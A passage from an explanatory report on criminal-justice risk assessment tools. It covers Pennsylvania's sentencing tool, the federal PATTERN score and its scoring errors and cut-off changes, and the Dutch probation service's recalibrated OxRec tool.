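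The conviction requirement is the most likely cause. To account for the whole fall, it would have to exclude at least 55 per cent of the people arrested for these crimes. This is possible, because victims of assault may refuse to testify and prosecutors may accept a guilty plea to a less serious charge, but it is a much larger share than the figures for general recidivism suggest. A shorter list of crimes against a person, or a different selection of offenders, would also have lowered the rate, and the commission gave no breakdown in 2019.

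The lower rate made an existing problem worse. Even when the rate was 11 per cent, the commission had found that too many people predicted to commit a crime against a person did not do so. It had kept the scale only to identify people at low risk, of whom about 4 per cent had the outcome. In July 2019 it proposed dropping the scale altogether.

The tool that judges now use therefore makes no separate prediction of violence. A new conviction for shoplifting counts as much as one for robbery. Act 95 concerned people who would reoffend and be a threat to public safety, but the remaining scale covers only reoffending. When the commission voted on the tool in September 2019, the Associated Press described it as a way to find defendants unlikely to be violent reoffenders, although it no longer predicted violence separately.

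### 52 per cent or 77 per cent

The proposal to drop the scale came from an outside review. The commission asked Carnegie Mellon University to check its work in December 2018. In May 2019, a team of master's students reported that the general scale performed moderately well by AUC and compared favourably with well-known tools. But 48 per cent of the people it classed as high risk did not reoffend, and the students advised using the scale only to identify low-risk people.

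The commission replied that this analysis was incomplete and published the following table.

| Prediction | Reconvicted | Not reconvicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3,507 | 19,431 | 22,938 |
| High risk | 11,947 | 10,967 | 22,914 |
| All | 15,454 | 30,398 | 45,852 |

The students had used the second row, where 11,947 of the 22,914 people predicted to be high risk, or 52 per cent, were reconvicted. The commission used the column for people who were reconvicted. The tool had predicted high risk for 11,947 of those 15,454 people, or 77 per cent.

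Both figures are correct. A judge sentencing a high-risk defendant needs the first, because the judge knows the label and wants to know whether the person will reoffend. The second would matter to an official reviewing several years of cases to see what share of the people who reoffended the tool had labelled high risk. Labelling everyone high risk would raise the second figure to 100 per cent.

The commission said its figures refuted "the myth that the instrument performs no better than a coin flip". They do, although the useful comparison is with random labelling of the same people. If officials had labelled half the sample high risk at random, about 34 per cent of that half would have been reconvicted, compared with 52 per cent of those the tool labelled high risk. The random half would have included about 50 per cent of everyone reconvicted, compared with 77 per cent for the tool's high-risk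 group. Treating the two rows as the only categories gives an AUC of about 0.71, which is respectable for a tool of this kind.

Overall, the tool's predictions were right for about 68 per cent of these people, only slightly more than the 66 per cent or so for whom a prediction of no reconviction would have been right.

The choice of outcome also affects the 52 per cent figure. Suppose 43 per cent of the sample had counted as recidivists, which was the share of white offenders with a new arrest in the earlier reanalysis. If the tool had still flagged 77 per cent of the recidivists and 36 per cent of the others, about 62 per cent of the high-risk group would have been recidivists. By requiring a conviction, the commission probably made its high-risk predictions look less accurate.

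A more serious problem with using the 77 per cent to defend the proposal is that the table's high-risk group contains half the sample, a division the commission did not propose. In the November 2018 version, the high-risk category held only about 16 per cent of offenders, or roughly 7,300 people in a sample of this size. Even if all of them had been reconvicted, they would have made up about 47 per cent of the 15,454 recidivists. In the version the commission adopted, the category held 4 per cent of offenders, so the maximum is about 12 per cent. The 77 per cent therefore cannot describe the category that courts would use under either version.

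### Moving the cut-off from 10 to 12

The students also recommended raising the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12, on a scale that runs to 18. The commission agreed that this would make the high-risk label more accurate. The change would also shrink the category from about 16 per cent of offenders to less than 5 per cent, so the tool would flag far fewer people for a fuller assessment.

The commission also objected to how the new cut-off would be chosen. It had previously set cut-offs by weighing false positives against false negatives, but dropped that method as too political and unsystematic. A cut-off one standard deviation from the average seemed more objective, and the commission thought it suited the statute's phrase "relative risk". It eventually voted for a cut-off of 12 anyway.

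The standard-deviation rule still involves a judgement about errors, because a cut-off of 10 produces some number of false positives for each recidivist it identifies, whether or not anyone discusses that number first. Like Virginia's quota, the rule also fixes the size of a category but not how dangerous its members are.

"Relative" also leaves open whom to compare a person with. In April 2018 the commission compared people with others whose current offences were similarly serious, using nine separate scales. By 2019 it compared everyone with everyone else. Someone with a long record who is convicted of a minor offence might stand out among minor offenders but not among all offenders, and so could lose the high-risk label without any change in their chance of reconviction.

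The example of sex shows how much the comparison matters. In the commission's sample, 35 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women reoffended, and the scale adds a point for being male. Because of constitutional objections, the commission asked the students to test the effect of removing that point. The commission's own figures for women, at the cut-off of 10, were as follows.

| Treatment of sex | Women at low risk | Women at high risk |
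|---|---|---|
| One point for being male | 30.5% | 7.9% |
| No points for sex | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Separate scales for men and women | 9.8% | 17.8% |

About 16 per cent of men were at each end under all three methods. Removing the point lowered every man's score by one, but the cut-offs also dropped by one, so men kept their places while women moved up. With separate scales, women are compared only with other women, so more of them are rated high risk even though women as a group reoffend less. The students recommended removing sex from the scale. The commission kept it, arguing that removal would make predictions less accurate for women without helping men.

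### From a label to a flag

The Pennsylvania Bar Association's governing body voted unanimously to ask the commission to reject the tool. As a compromise, it suggested that if the purpose was to get judges better reports before sentencing, probation offices could prepare the reports and judges could read them without seeing the score.

The commission accepted much of this in July 2019. It had planned to give judges a summary showing the person's risk category, and its April 2018 proposal would have required them to disclose the category in open court. Instead, it proposed to print only a recommendation for a risk-need-responsivity report, worded the same for people at low and high risk. The form now in force recommends "additional information", and Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.5* prohibits any mention of the risk category.

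The tool's use changed less than what judges see. The April 2018 proposal already told judges not to treat the score as a reason to raise or lower a sentence, and recommended a fuller report for people at either end of the scale. But it defined the tool as one the court would use to determine the sentence. Since July 2019 the tool has been defined as a way to identify cases that need more information.

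This makes the tool's errors less harmful. A 48 per cent error rate among high-risk people is a strong argument against using a high score to support a prison term, but when the score only prompts a report, a false positive takes up some hours of a probation officer's time. This difference makes the students' first recommendation easier to reconcile with the commission's refusal, because the students were reviewing a version that would have shown judges the label.

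Even with the label hidden, a judge can work out the score, because the commission publishes the factors, scales and recidivism rates, and the judge already knows the defendant's age and record. A judge who doesn't work it out may take the flag as a warning of high risk. That would usually be a mistake, since 18 per cent of offenders are at low risk and 4 per cent at high risk, so about four in five flagged people are at low risk. Virginia's judges seem to have read a similar warning into their state's form.

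The judge no longer receives the state's risk rating, but the fuller report may include another from the probation office's own tool. The reports that the commission proposed in July 2019 would match the level of service to a person's risk, so whoever writes one has to assess that risk.

It is also not obvious that judges most need more information about people with extreme scores. The commission argues that these people's risk is unusual for their offence and record, that intensive programmes work best for people with high risk and high needs, and that people with low risk and low needs may be candidates for diversion. But a man with an average score and a serious heroin addiction gets no flag, although a report on his addiction might change his sentence. The score predicts reconviction, but the new use requires predicting whether more information would help.

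The tool was to cover more kinds of cases even as its use narrowed. The April 2018 plan began with felonies in which the judge was free to choose the sentence. The July 2019 proposal added misdemeanours but left out negotiated pleas, where the prosecution and defence agree on a sentence or a range. Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.3*, which governs the version in force, does not list negotiated pleas among its exclusions. A report has less influence in those cases because the agreement limits the judge's choice.

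After the commission's vote, the legislature made a small change to the statute's subsection on alternative sentences through Act 115 of December 2019. The uses listed in Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Section 2154.7* (2019) now include the intensity, conditions and duration of supervision. The sentence about reoffending and public safety did not change.

### The critics and the commission's replies

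The commission adopted the tool by seven votes to two, despite broad opposition. JustLeadershipUSA, a group that campaigns against imprisonment, said in its *Statement From JustLeaderhipUSA On Pennsylvania Commission On Sentencing's Consideration Of A New* (2018) that it opposes risk tools at every stage of the criminal process. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, studied the public testimony and found that doubts about racial bias, sex discrimination and due process persisted even though the process was unusually open, with many hearings and published reports. The main issue was therefore not the kind of secrecy Loomis complained about in Wisconsin.

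The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group, and a centre at New York University's law school together raised the most detailed objections. They argued that criminal history is a proxy for race, because police have arrested black people more often for crimes that different races commit at similar rates. On this view, a tool that predicts recidivism accurately will reproduce existing disparities. They asked the commission to go no further until it had tested whether the tool would reduce imprisonment and racial disparities.

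The critics objected that reconviction is the wrong thing to predict. The commission replied that it had excluded race and county, used convictions, and found similar accuracy across races. That addresses a different objection, that the tool predicts reconviction badly for black offenders, and the commission's accuracy figures cannot refute the one the critics made. The critics did overstate their case when they claimed that recidivism rates reflect differences in treatment and not in criminal activity, since the evidence supports this much better for drug offences than for violence.

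The AI Now Institute also objected to borrowing probation tools for sentencing. All but two of the state's counties already used some kind of risk and needs assessment, mostly to set caseloads. Philadelphia's reportedly included a person's zip code, which the critics regarded as a proxy for segregation and patterns of policing. An error that sends someone to the wrong probation officer is much less serious than one that affects a sentence.

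The commission seems to have accepted this point. In the version in force, it "expressly disavows" using county tools at sentencing if they were not designed for it, are not transparent, or rely on fixed factors that the commission has rejected. But its estimate of the workload had depended on those county assessments. The July 2019 proposal would have flagged about 9,750 cases a year, and the commission expected assessments to increase by only 11 per cent where counties could prepare their existing ones before sentencing instead of afterwards. If most county tools are unsuitable, someone has to pay for new ones.

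The critics also predicted that nobody would write the reports without full funding. The commission had asked the public whether the tool's use should depend on funding, but the rules in force contain no such condition. A judge must consider additional information if someone provides it, and must record whether anyone did, but need not order it. The commission had found that judges ordered pre-sentence reports in fewer than a third of cases, and that these reports rarely covered the needs that treatment could address.

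Critics also feared that the tool would put more people in prison. The commission replied that judges tend to overestimate risk, so better information should help defendants, and it disavowed any use of the tool to increase punishment. That disavowal does not bind judges, and it does not cover the report that the tool prompts. The tool also seems to have little capacity to reduce the prison population. Of the 9,750 cases a year that the commission expected to flag, only about 1,000 had led to state prison, and some of those would have involved high-risk offenders whom judges were unlikely to divert.

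### Testing the tool again

For the version in force, *Section 305.2* of the Pennsylvania Code required the commission to analyse the tool's impact after its first year, including sentencing patterns and racial effects. The commission must also revalidate the tool every three years.

The second duty matters because the tool ranks people convicted in the 2020s by what predicted reconviction among people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Policing, drug use and prosecution have changed since then. In Chicago, a similar gap between generations led models to overestimate the chance of arrest by more than half.

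Three years is a short interval between revalidations when the outcome itself takes three years to observe. Someone given a community sentence on the day the tool took effect, 1 July 2020, would complete the follow-up in July 2023, and a conviction for an arrest near the end would come later. For people sent to prison, the three years start only on release. A first revalidation on schedule would therefore have had to rely on people sentenced before the tool took effect, or on a shorter follow-up. Any follow-up covering 2020 and 2021 would also have included part of the pandemic, when courts were closed or delayed and convictions were harder to obtain.

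The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing now lists a revalidation of the tool among its reports. In November 2024 the rules still described a tool built on the 2004–2006 sample, with cut-offs of 5 and 12.

A revalidation compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it can show that the recidivism rates are out of date or that a factor no longer predicts reconviction. That comparison is not enough to tell whether flagged defendants received better reports, or whether those reports kept anyone out of prison. The first-year study, which the rules require only once, comes closer to answering those questions because the commission must examine what information reached the judge and how sentences changed.

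## PATTERN: a US federal prison score meant to direct programmes and also used to decide release

Pennsylvania's tool affects what a judge learns before sentencing, whereas US federal prison staff use PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to score people after a judge has set their sentence. The score affects how much of the sentence a person serves in prison and how much at home, in a halfway house or under supervision in the community.

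Congress required a tool of this kind in the First Step Act, which became law in December 2018. The Justice Department developed PATTERN, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons has used it since January 2020.

### Three jobs for one score

The Act requires the bureau to classify every prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Staff must use the assessments to place people in programmes that reduce reoffending, and must reassess participants at least once a year. The Justice Department must check that the assessments rely on signs of progress that can change in prison. The risk level also affects "time credits", which move people out of prison sooner.

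GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, explains how the credits work. The Act excludes people convicted of certain offences, many of them violent or sexual. Everyone else can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days. A person at minimum or low risk whose level has not risen over two assessments in a row earns 15 days. Over 360 days, that is 180 days of credit instead of 120. People at medium or high risk can use their credits only if the warden approves their petition.

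Each of these jobs requires a different prediction. Staff choosing a programme need to know how much it would change this person's behaviour, which is a treatment effect. Staff measuring progress need to know whether the person's risk has changed since the last assessment, and preferably why. Staff deciding on early release need to know how likely the person is to offend if released now instead of later. PATTERN estimates only the chance of a recorded outcome within three years of release, whenever that release happens.

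The credits also conflict with the risk principle, which recommends the most intensive treatment for high-risk people. Under the Act, these people have the weakest incentive to take part, because they earn credits more slowly and may not be able to use them.

The bureau identifies needs with a separate tool, SPARC-13, which covers 13 areas such as substance use, education and anger. GAO reports that its first validation, in September 2024, found that some of the assessments did not measure the needs they were meant to. Most prisoners were not in programmes that addressed their needs.

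In August 2025 the bureau offered 48 approved programmes and 73 other "productive activities". By GAO's count, completing a course lowers the risk score for only ten of the programmes and one of the activities. Completing anger management does not lower the score, although an evaluation found that the programme had a small effect on recidivism. It was one of only two programmes that the bureau had finished evaluating by September 2025.

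The credits are no longer closely tied to programmes either. Under the Act, prisoners earn them for "successful participation", but the bureau awards them for being in "earning status". People keep this status unless, for example, they decline a recommended programme or go into disciplinary segregation. They can therefore earn credits without attending a programme, which protects people in prisons with no places to offer but makes a person's total credits poor evidence of rehabilitation.

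### What counts as recidivism

PATTERN has four scales, which cover general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by the Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, defines general recidivism as any return to the bureau's custody, or any new arrest, within three years of release. Drink-driving arrests count, but arrests for other traffic offences do not. It defines violent recidivism as a new arrest within three years for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent offence. Staff use whichever of the two scales puts the person in the higher category.

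The general score counts returns to custody, including those a court orders for a technical violation without a new arrest, so it partly predicts how strictly officials will supervise a person and respond to violations. Pennsylvania's commission also combined new arrests with returns for technical violations in April 2018, but later dropped the technical violations, which the federal definition still includes.

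Of the people released in the year to September 2019, 46.8 per cent of men and 31.4 per cent of women met the general definition of recidivism. The review does not separate new arrests from returns to prison without a new arrest. The violent definition was met by 18.9 per cent of men and 5.5 per cent of women, so about three in five of the men who counted as recidivists had no new arrest for violence.

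### The first versions and their errors

The Act gave the Justice Department 210 days to release the tool, and a government shutdown used up part of that time. The department hired three researchers in April 2019 and published their work in July. Its *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* called it "a good initial step". The researchers built the scales from data on about 149,000 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, and tested them on about 74,000 released in the next two years.

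The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) introduced version 1.2 of the tool, revised after public comment. The researchers removed two factors that critics thought worsened racial disparities: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to serve the sentence. They added the time since a person's last misconduct report and since their last serious one, and counted more kinds of programme. The AUC for men's general recidivism fell only from 0.80 to 0.79.

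Later that year the National Institute of Justice hired two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to check the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the errors they found. Some were in the published scoring instructions:

| Item | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time since serious misconduct, men's violent scale | 0, 2, 4 or 6 points | 0, 1, 2 or 3 points |
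| Time since serious misconduct, women's general scale | 0, 1, 2 or 3 points | 0, 2, 4 or 6 points |
| Criminal history, women's violent scale | 0 to 20 points | 0 to 10 points |
| Minimum risk, men's general scale | Below 11 | Below 9 |

The errors in the data were more serious, because the developers had fitted the model to different facts from those staff were scoring. They had used age at release, while staff used age at assessment. Their count of "completed" programmes actually recorded participation, and each day of work in the federal prison industries counted as a separate work programme. People who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential treatment, which earns fewer points. When the consultants corrected the data and reran the model, 37 of its 60 possible weights changed.

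They then compared the old and corrected models on the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020. The correction would have changed the risk level of 14,170 people, or 10.8 per cent. The line between medium and low risk matters most for credits, and the correction would have moved 2,893 people down across it and 2,585 up.

In the first version of the report, released on 20 January 2021, the department promised to reassess all 14,170 people. It then reduced the number to 1,745, those whose category had changed because of the errors in the instructions, saying that the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. Everyone's scores were therefore still based on weights from the faulty data until version 1.3 came into use in May 2022.

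Scoring by hand caused even more disagreement. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that a computer calculation gave more than 20 per cent of prisoners a different risk level from the one staff had recorded. Staff struggled most with counting misconduct reports and programmes, but also made mistakes on simpler items. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

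### Moving the line between low and medium risk

Hester and Labrecque rebuilt the tool from the corrected data as version 1.3. The cut-offs on the men's general scale changed. The points for some items changed too, so the same total does not mean the same thing in versions 1.2 and 1.3.

| Risk level | Version 1.2, corrected 2021 | Version 1.3, as proposed December 2021 | Version 1.3, in use since May 2022 |
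|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8 or less | 11 or less | 5 or less |
| Low | 9 to 30 | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 |
| Medium | 31 to 43 | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 |
| High | 44 or more | 45 or more | 55 or more |

For the December 2021 proposal, the consultants chose cut-offs that would keep each category's share of people and recidivism rate as close as possible to those in version 1.2. They concluded that the original developers had apparently also let the size of the categories determine the thresholds. High risk on the general scales began at 1.66 times the average recidivism rate in the first version and at 1.5 times in version 1.2, yet the categories stayed about the same size. Virginia's cut-off also came from a fixed share of offenders, but the legislature had specified that share.

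In April 2022 the Attorney General set different cut-offs for the general scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) gives three reasons for the change, which were to let more people earn the extra credits, reduce racial disparities in who could earn them, and continue protecting public safety. Compared with the December proposal, men who scored between 33 and 39 became low risk instead of medium. The cut-offs for violence stayed the same. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, dates the change to 7 May 2022.

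The effect is visible in two groups of men whom the institute scored with version 1.3, one with each set of cut-offs.

| Men's general scale | December 2021 cut-offs, released 2014–15 | May 2022 cut-offs, released 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 57% | 48% |
| Recidivism among those rated medium or high | 67% | 68% |
| Recidivism among those rated minimum or low | 23% | 27% |
| Non-recidivists rated medium or high | 36% | 29% |
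| Recidivists rated minimum or low | 21% | 30% |

The groups were released in different years, but the scale ranked people in both about equally well, so most of the difference probably comes from the cut-offs. Fewer people who would stay out of trouble missed the extra credits, but more people who would get into trouble qualified for them.

*The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, by contrast urged the department to resist turning PATTERN into a tool for reducing the prison population at the expense of public safety. The Attorney General's change did increase the number of people eligible for more credits, and officials said so openly. Whether it harmed public safety depends on what the newly eligible people do after leaving prison earlier. These error rates cannot show that, because they describe people released before the credits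 existed.

The change to the general scale also gave more influence to the violent scale, which nobody had altered. Among men released in 2014 and 2015, the violent scale moved only 1.1 per cent from the lower-risk group, where the general scale had put them, to the higher-risk group. With the new cut-offs, it moved 4.5 per cent of men released in 2019.

### How well the score predicts

The institute has published tests of version 1.3 on four successive years of releases.

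| Review published | Year of release | People | AUC across the four scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2016 | 42,353 | 0.75–0.79 |
| December 2021 | 2017 | 38,333 | 0.77–0.79 |
| March 2023 | 2018 | 37,874 | 0.76–0.78 |
| August 2024 | 2019 | 40,293 | 0.75–0.78 |

These are fiscal years, which end in September. The AUCs are for each person's last assessment before release, and they are near the top of the range that Eaglin gives for such tools. Scores from the first assessment predict less well: for men released in 2019, the AUC on the general scale was 0.74 at the first assessment and 0.78 at the last.

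The test results warrant some caution, partly because Hester and Labrecque, who rebuilt the tool, have also tested it each year since, though they have published one revalidation in a peer-reviewed journal (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*). More importantly, everyone in the tests left prison before the bureau began using PATTERN, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards from stored records. None of these people had been able to shorten their time in prison by lowering a PATTERN score.

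### Whether programmes lower the score

In its August 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice compared the first and last assessments of the 34,093 people who had at least two. On the general scales, men's scores fell by an average of 7.5 points and women's by 7.7. About 30 per cent of people moved to a lower risk level and about 3 per cent to a higher one.

Part of the fall in scores comes from ageing. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age, and a man over 60 gets none. Changes in age points accounted for 32 per cent of the average fall on the men's general scale and 47 per cent on the men's violent scale, but only 17 and 7 per cent on the women's scales. The rest could come from programmes, schooling or drug treatment, or from time passing since an old act of violence or a misconduct report. The review does not report how much programmes contributed.

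It can be hard to change the score through programmes. A man who turns 30 loses seven points on the general scale. Completing two or three of the programmes in the main count takes off only six, and he needs at least four to lose nine. A man under 26 with the longest criminal record has 75 points from his age and record alone. If he earned a high school diploma and completed residential drug treatment, two work programmes and 11 others, he would lose 20 points and still be high risk, at 55. With the same record and achievements at 41, he would score 34 and be low risk.

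People whose risk level fell reoffended less. On the men's general scale, 36 per cent of them had a new arrest or return to custody within three years, compared with 47 per cent of those whose level stayed the same and 65 per cent of those whose level rose. The evidence is more convincing when the comparison is between men who started with the same score. Among them, each additional point by the last assessment was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of general recidivism.

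This supports using a recent score in place of an old one, but it does not show that programmes reduced anyone's risk. The men who completed them may already have been more determined to stay out of prison. Completing a programme can now contribute to earlier release, so people will enrol for the points as well as the help. This could weaken the link, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The next review was due to cover people released in the year to September 2020, who were the first that staff had scored before release. The institute warned that the pandemic would complicate the results because it affected early releases, policing and arrests.

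### The same score, different rates

The Act requires the department to look for unwarranted differences in recidivism between groups with the same classification. The August 2024 review compares people with the same score but different races or ethnicities. For each group, the table gives the chance of the recorded outcome minus the chance for white people, in percentage points. A negative number means the score overpredicts for that group relative to white people.

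| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 |

*Not statistically significant.

The general scale therefore overestimates black men's risk compared with white men's, and the violent scale underestimates it. The general scale underestimates Native American men's risk, and that error is larger than its error for black men. Among men it rated minimum or low risk, 53 per cent of Native American men had a new arrest or returned to custody, compared with 27 per cent of all men.

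The figure for black men has also grown. The December 2021 review found no significant difference on the general scale among men released in 2014 and 2015. The difference was about 2 points for 2016, 3 for 2017 and more than 6 for 2019. The institute applied the same items, points and definition of recidivism to every release year, so the tool cannot explain the growth. The institute suggests that changes in groups' arrest rates may have contributed. If so, this is proxy drift through recording practice, and it would have gone unnoticed without the yearly tests.

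These comparisons treat the recorded outcome as correct. If drug arrests exaggerate black people's offending, as the evidence on COMPAS suggested, the general scale overpredicts by more than the table shows.

According to *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, a news summary from the criminal justice association NCJA, the Justice Department said that version 1.3 would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues". The new cut-offs made a larger share of minority prisoners eligible for the extra credits, but they could not change how often people with a given score reoffend.

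### A reconviction measure that has yet to arrive

In September 2022 the department asked outside experts and advocates how to improve the tool. They urged it to consider a narrower definition of recidivism, such as one based on convictions. A year later the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) announced a partnership with the university's data science staff and students to find out which released people had new convictions.

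The institute hoped this might reduce some of the racial differences, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data. By then the department had been considering a new definition for more than three years and still used the old one. Pennsylvania's commission made the same switch within months, but it had conviction records for the people in its sample.

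A switch would also require new weights and cut-offs. Fewer people would count as recidivists, so if the cut-offs were chosen to keep the categories the same size, every category would have a lower recidivism rate. The department could then report that low-risk prisoners had become safer, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

The Act requires a review every year. The August 2024 review was still the latest when GAO published its audit, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reports, *AG Reports on FSA*, included nothing newer on PATTERN that month. A separate requirement to send Congress an annual report on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

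Recent policy changes have concerned the use of credits more than the score. GAO found that the bureau generally applied credits in full towards early supervised release, but not towards a halfway house or home confinement. Sharman, in *BOP Announces New Conditional Placement Date Calculation*, reports that on 20 October 2025 the bureau changed how it calculates transfer dates, and expects prisoners to see more concrete results.

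People can still miss out on credits when the bureau scores them late. Among 57,902 people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024, the bureau completed only about 75 per cent of first risk assessments within its 28-day limit. Someone needs two low ratings in a row to earn credits at the higher rate, and a late reassessment delays the second. In December 2025 the bureau said it would start work on an automatic monthly reassessment after replacing its main records system, which it expected to do in September 2026.

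### Choosing people for home confinement in 2020

The bureau found another use for the score within weeks of adopting it. On 26 March 2020 the Attorney General sent the bureau a memorandum on prioritising home confinement during the covid-19 pandemic. The National Institute of Justice wrote in January 2021 that the PATTERN score was one of several factors the bureau used to decide who was suitable for home confinement.

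PATTERN predicts arrest or return to custody over the three years after release. Nobody had designed it for choosing whom to send home during an outbreak. An official making that choice needs to know how dangerous infection would be for each prisoner and what that person might do at home, under supervision, for the rest of the sentence. The two aims overlap somewhat, because older people score lower and were more likely to die of covid-19. But a 28-year-old with a serious lung disease gets the same 28 points for age as a healthy one.

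The bureau was also using the version with the scoring errors, and staff were still filling in the forms by hand. The institute argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, since the pandemic had kept people from taking part in programmes. But the errors could still have affected decisions about home confinement, where a wrong category could have counted against someone trying to leave a prison with an outbreak. The report does not estimate how many people this affected.

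### Challenges in court

Prisoners have asked federal courts to correct their scores. One man serving 46 months for illegally possessing a gun objected that the bureau had treated his conviction as a violent offence, which adds five points to a man's general score and seven to his violent score. A US district court denied his petition in 2025. In a 2026 case before the federal court for the Southern District of West Virginia, another prisoner argued that two points for "history of violence" had kept him out of the low-risk category. He wanted his credits calculated as if he had been low risk since the Act became law.

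In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a prisoner argued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia that PATTERN did not meet all the terms of the section of the First Step Act that required it. He said the bureau was therefore denying him incentives for taking part in programmes and the chance to use his time credits to shorten his sentence. The court dismissed the case, so the bureau did not have to change the tool.

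## The Netherlands: a probation score whose inputs and formulas changed while its purpose did not

Dutch probation officers used a faulty risk score, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), from 2018 until 2025, and nobody in the probation service noticed. The errors in PATTERN were found within about a year because Congress required regular reviews. The main account of the Dutch errors is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026 by the national inspectorate for justice and security, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

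Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. Their officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, and recommend conditions that might prevent another crime, such as treatment or a ban from certain places. An officer first gathers information on nine areas of a person's life, including housing, finances and addiction. The officer then answers 13 questions for OxRec, sees the result and makes a final judgement of the risk. The software copies OxRec's percentages and risk category into the report for the court. In 2023 and 2024, officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year.

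The service adopted OxRec to make its advice as objective as possible, and that is still the reason it gives for using it.

### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Researchers at Oxford University built OxRec in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. It estimates a person's chance of committing any new offence, and of committing a violent one, within one year and within two. In the Dutch version, a chance below 30 per cent of any reoffending within two years counts as low risk, and 50 per cent or more counts as high. For violence, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

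Before adopting the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the test, which used records of 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation. The Dutch prisoners were more likely than the Swedish ones to have committed violence and to use drugs, but a smaller share reoffended within two years (44 per cent, compared with 59 per cent). Among the people on probation, the rate was 28 per cent.

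The score also ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The Inspectorate gives an AUC of 0.68 for the Netherlands and 0.75 for Sweden. Tools often lose some accuracy when they are used in another country. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.71 there.

The service then used OxRec more widely than the developers had tested it. Everyone in the Dutch study had been convicted, but officers also score suspects, some of whom a court may acquit. They also use the tool in supervision cases, although Fazel and colleagues had warned that it describes risk only at the moment of release from prison and cannot be used to monitor risk in the community.

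### Recalibration without new weights

The Swedish formula greatly overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developers recalibrated it. Both versions have the same form:

risk within two years = 1 − S^exp(k × T)

T is the total of a person's weights, such as 0.571 for drug misuse. S is the share of people expected not to reoffend when T is zero, and k stretches or shrinks the differences between people. For any reoffending, the Swedish formula has an S of 0.2857 and a k of 1. Fazel and colleagues changed these to 0.4450 and 0.8604 for Dutch prisoners, and to 0.5612 and 0.7741 for people outside prison. The formulas give these estimates:

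| Total weight (T) | Swedish formula | Dutch prisoners | Dutch people outside prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 0 | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 71% | 57% |

Recalibration lowered every estimate in the table, but it multiplied all the weights by the same k. A fact that counted for twice as much as another in Sweden therefore still does in the Netherlands. People within each group also keep their places in the ranking, so recalibration cannot improve the AUC.

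Fazel and colleagues thought new weights were unnecessary because the predicted number of reoffenders now matched the actual number. They accepted that a country where individual factors had very different effects might need a new model, but their method assumed the effects were the same. The Inspectorate argues that the service should have had the model retrained, either on the data from the validation study or on the cases officers had handled since 2018. The Inspectorate's argument is stronger, because the predicted and actual totals can match even when some weights are too high and others too low.

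### Inputs that changed their meaning

Eleven of the 13 questions are defined differently than in the Swedish data. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for one's children. A mother at home with her children therefore gets the weight that the researchers calculated for people in paid work.

Such a change can go unnoticed when the totals are similar. In the Swedish data, 22 per cent of prisoners had a diagnosed alcohol disorder. The Dutch files had no such diagnosis, so Fazel and colleagues substituted a note that the person was "drinking a lot", which applied to 21 per cent of prisoners. The shares are almost equal, but many heavy drinkers have no diagnosis. The researchers recommended more precise definitions for use in practice, and thought the differences might have contributed to the lower accuracy.

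The service left out two facts that the Swedish model used. One was migration background, because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination. Everyone instead receives 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one.

Although this adjustment was meant to prevent discrimination, it slightly raised the scores of people with a migration background compared with the original Swedish model. In that model, the weight for a migration background is negative (−0.1275 for any reoffending), so it slightly lowered a person's score. For a prisoner whose other weights add up to zero, the estimate using the full weight would be about 52 per cent with a migration background and about 56 per cent without one. The Dutch version gives 54 per cent in both cases.

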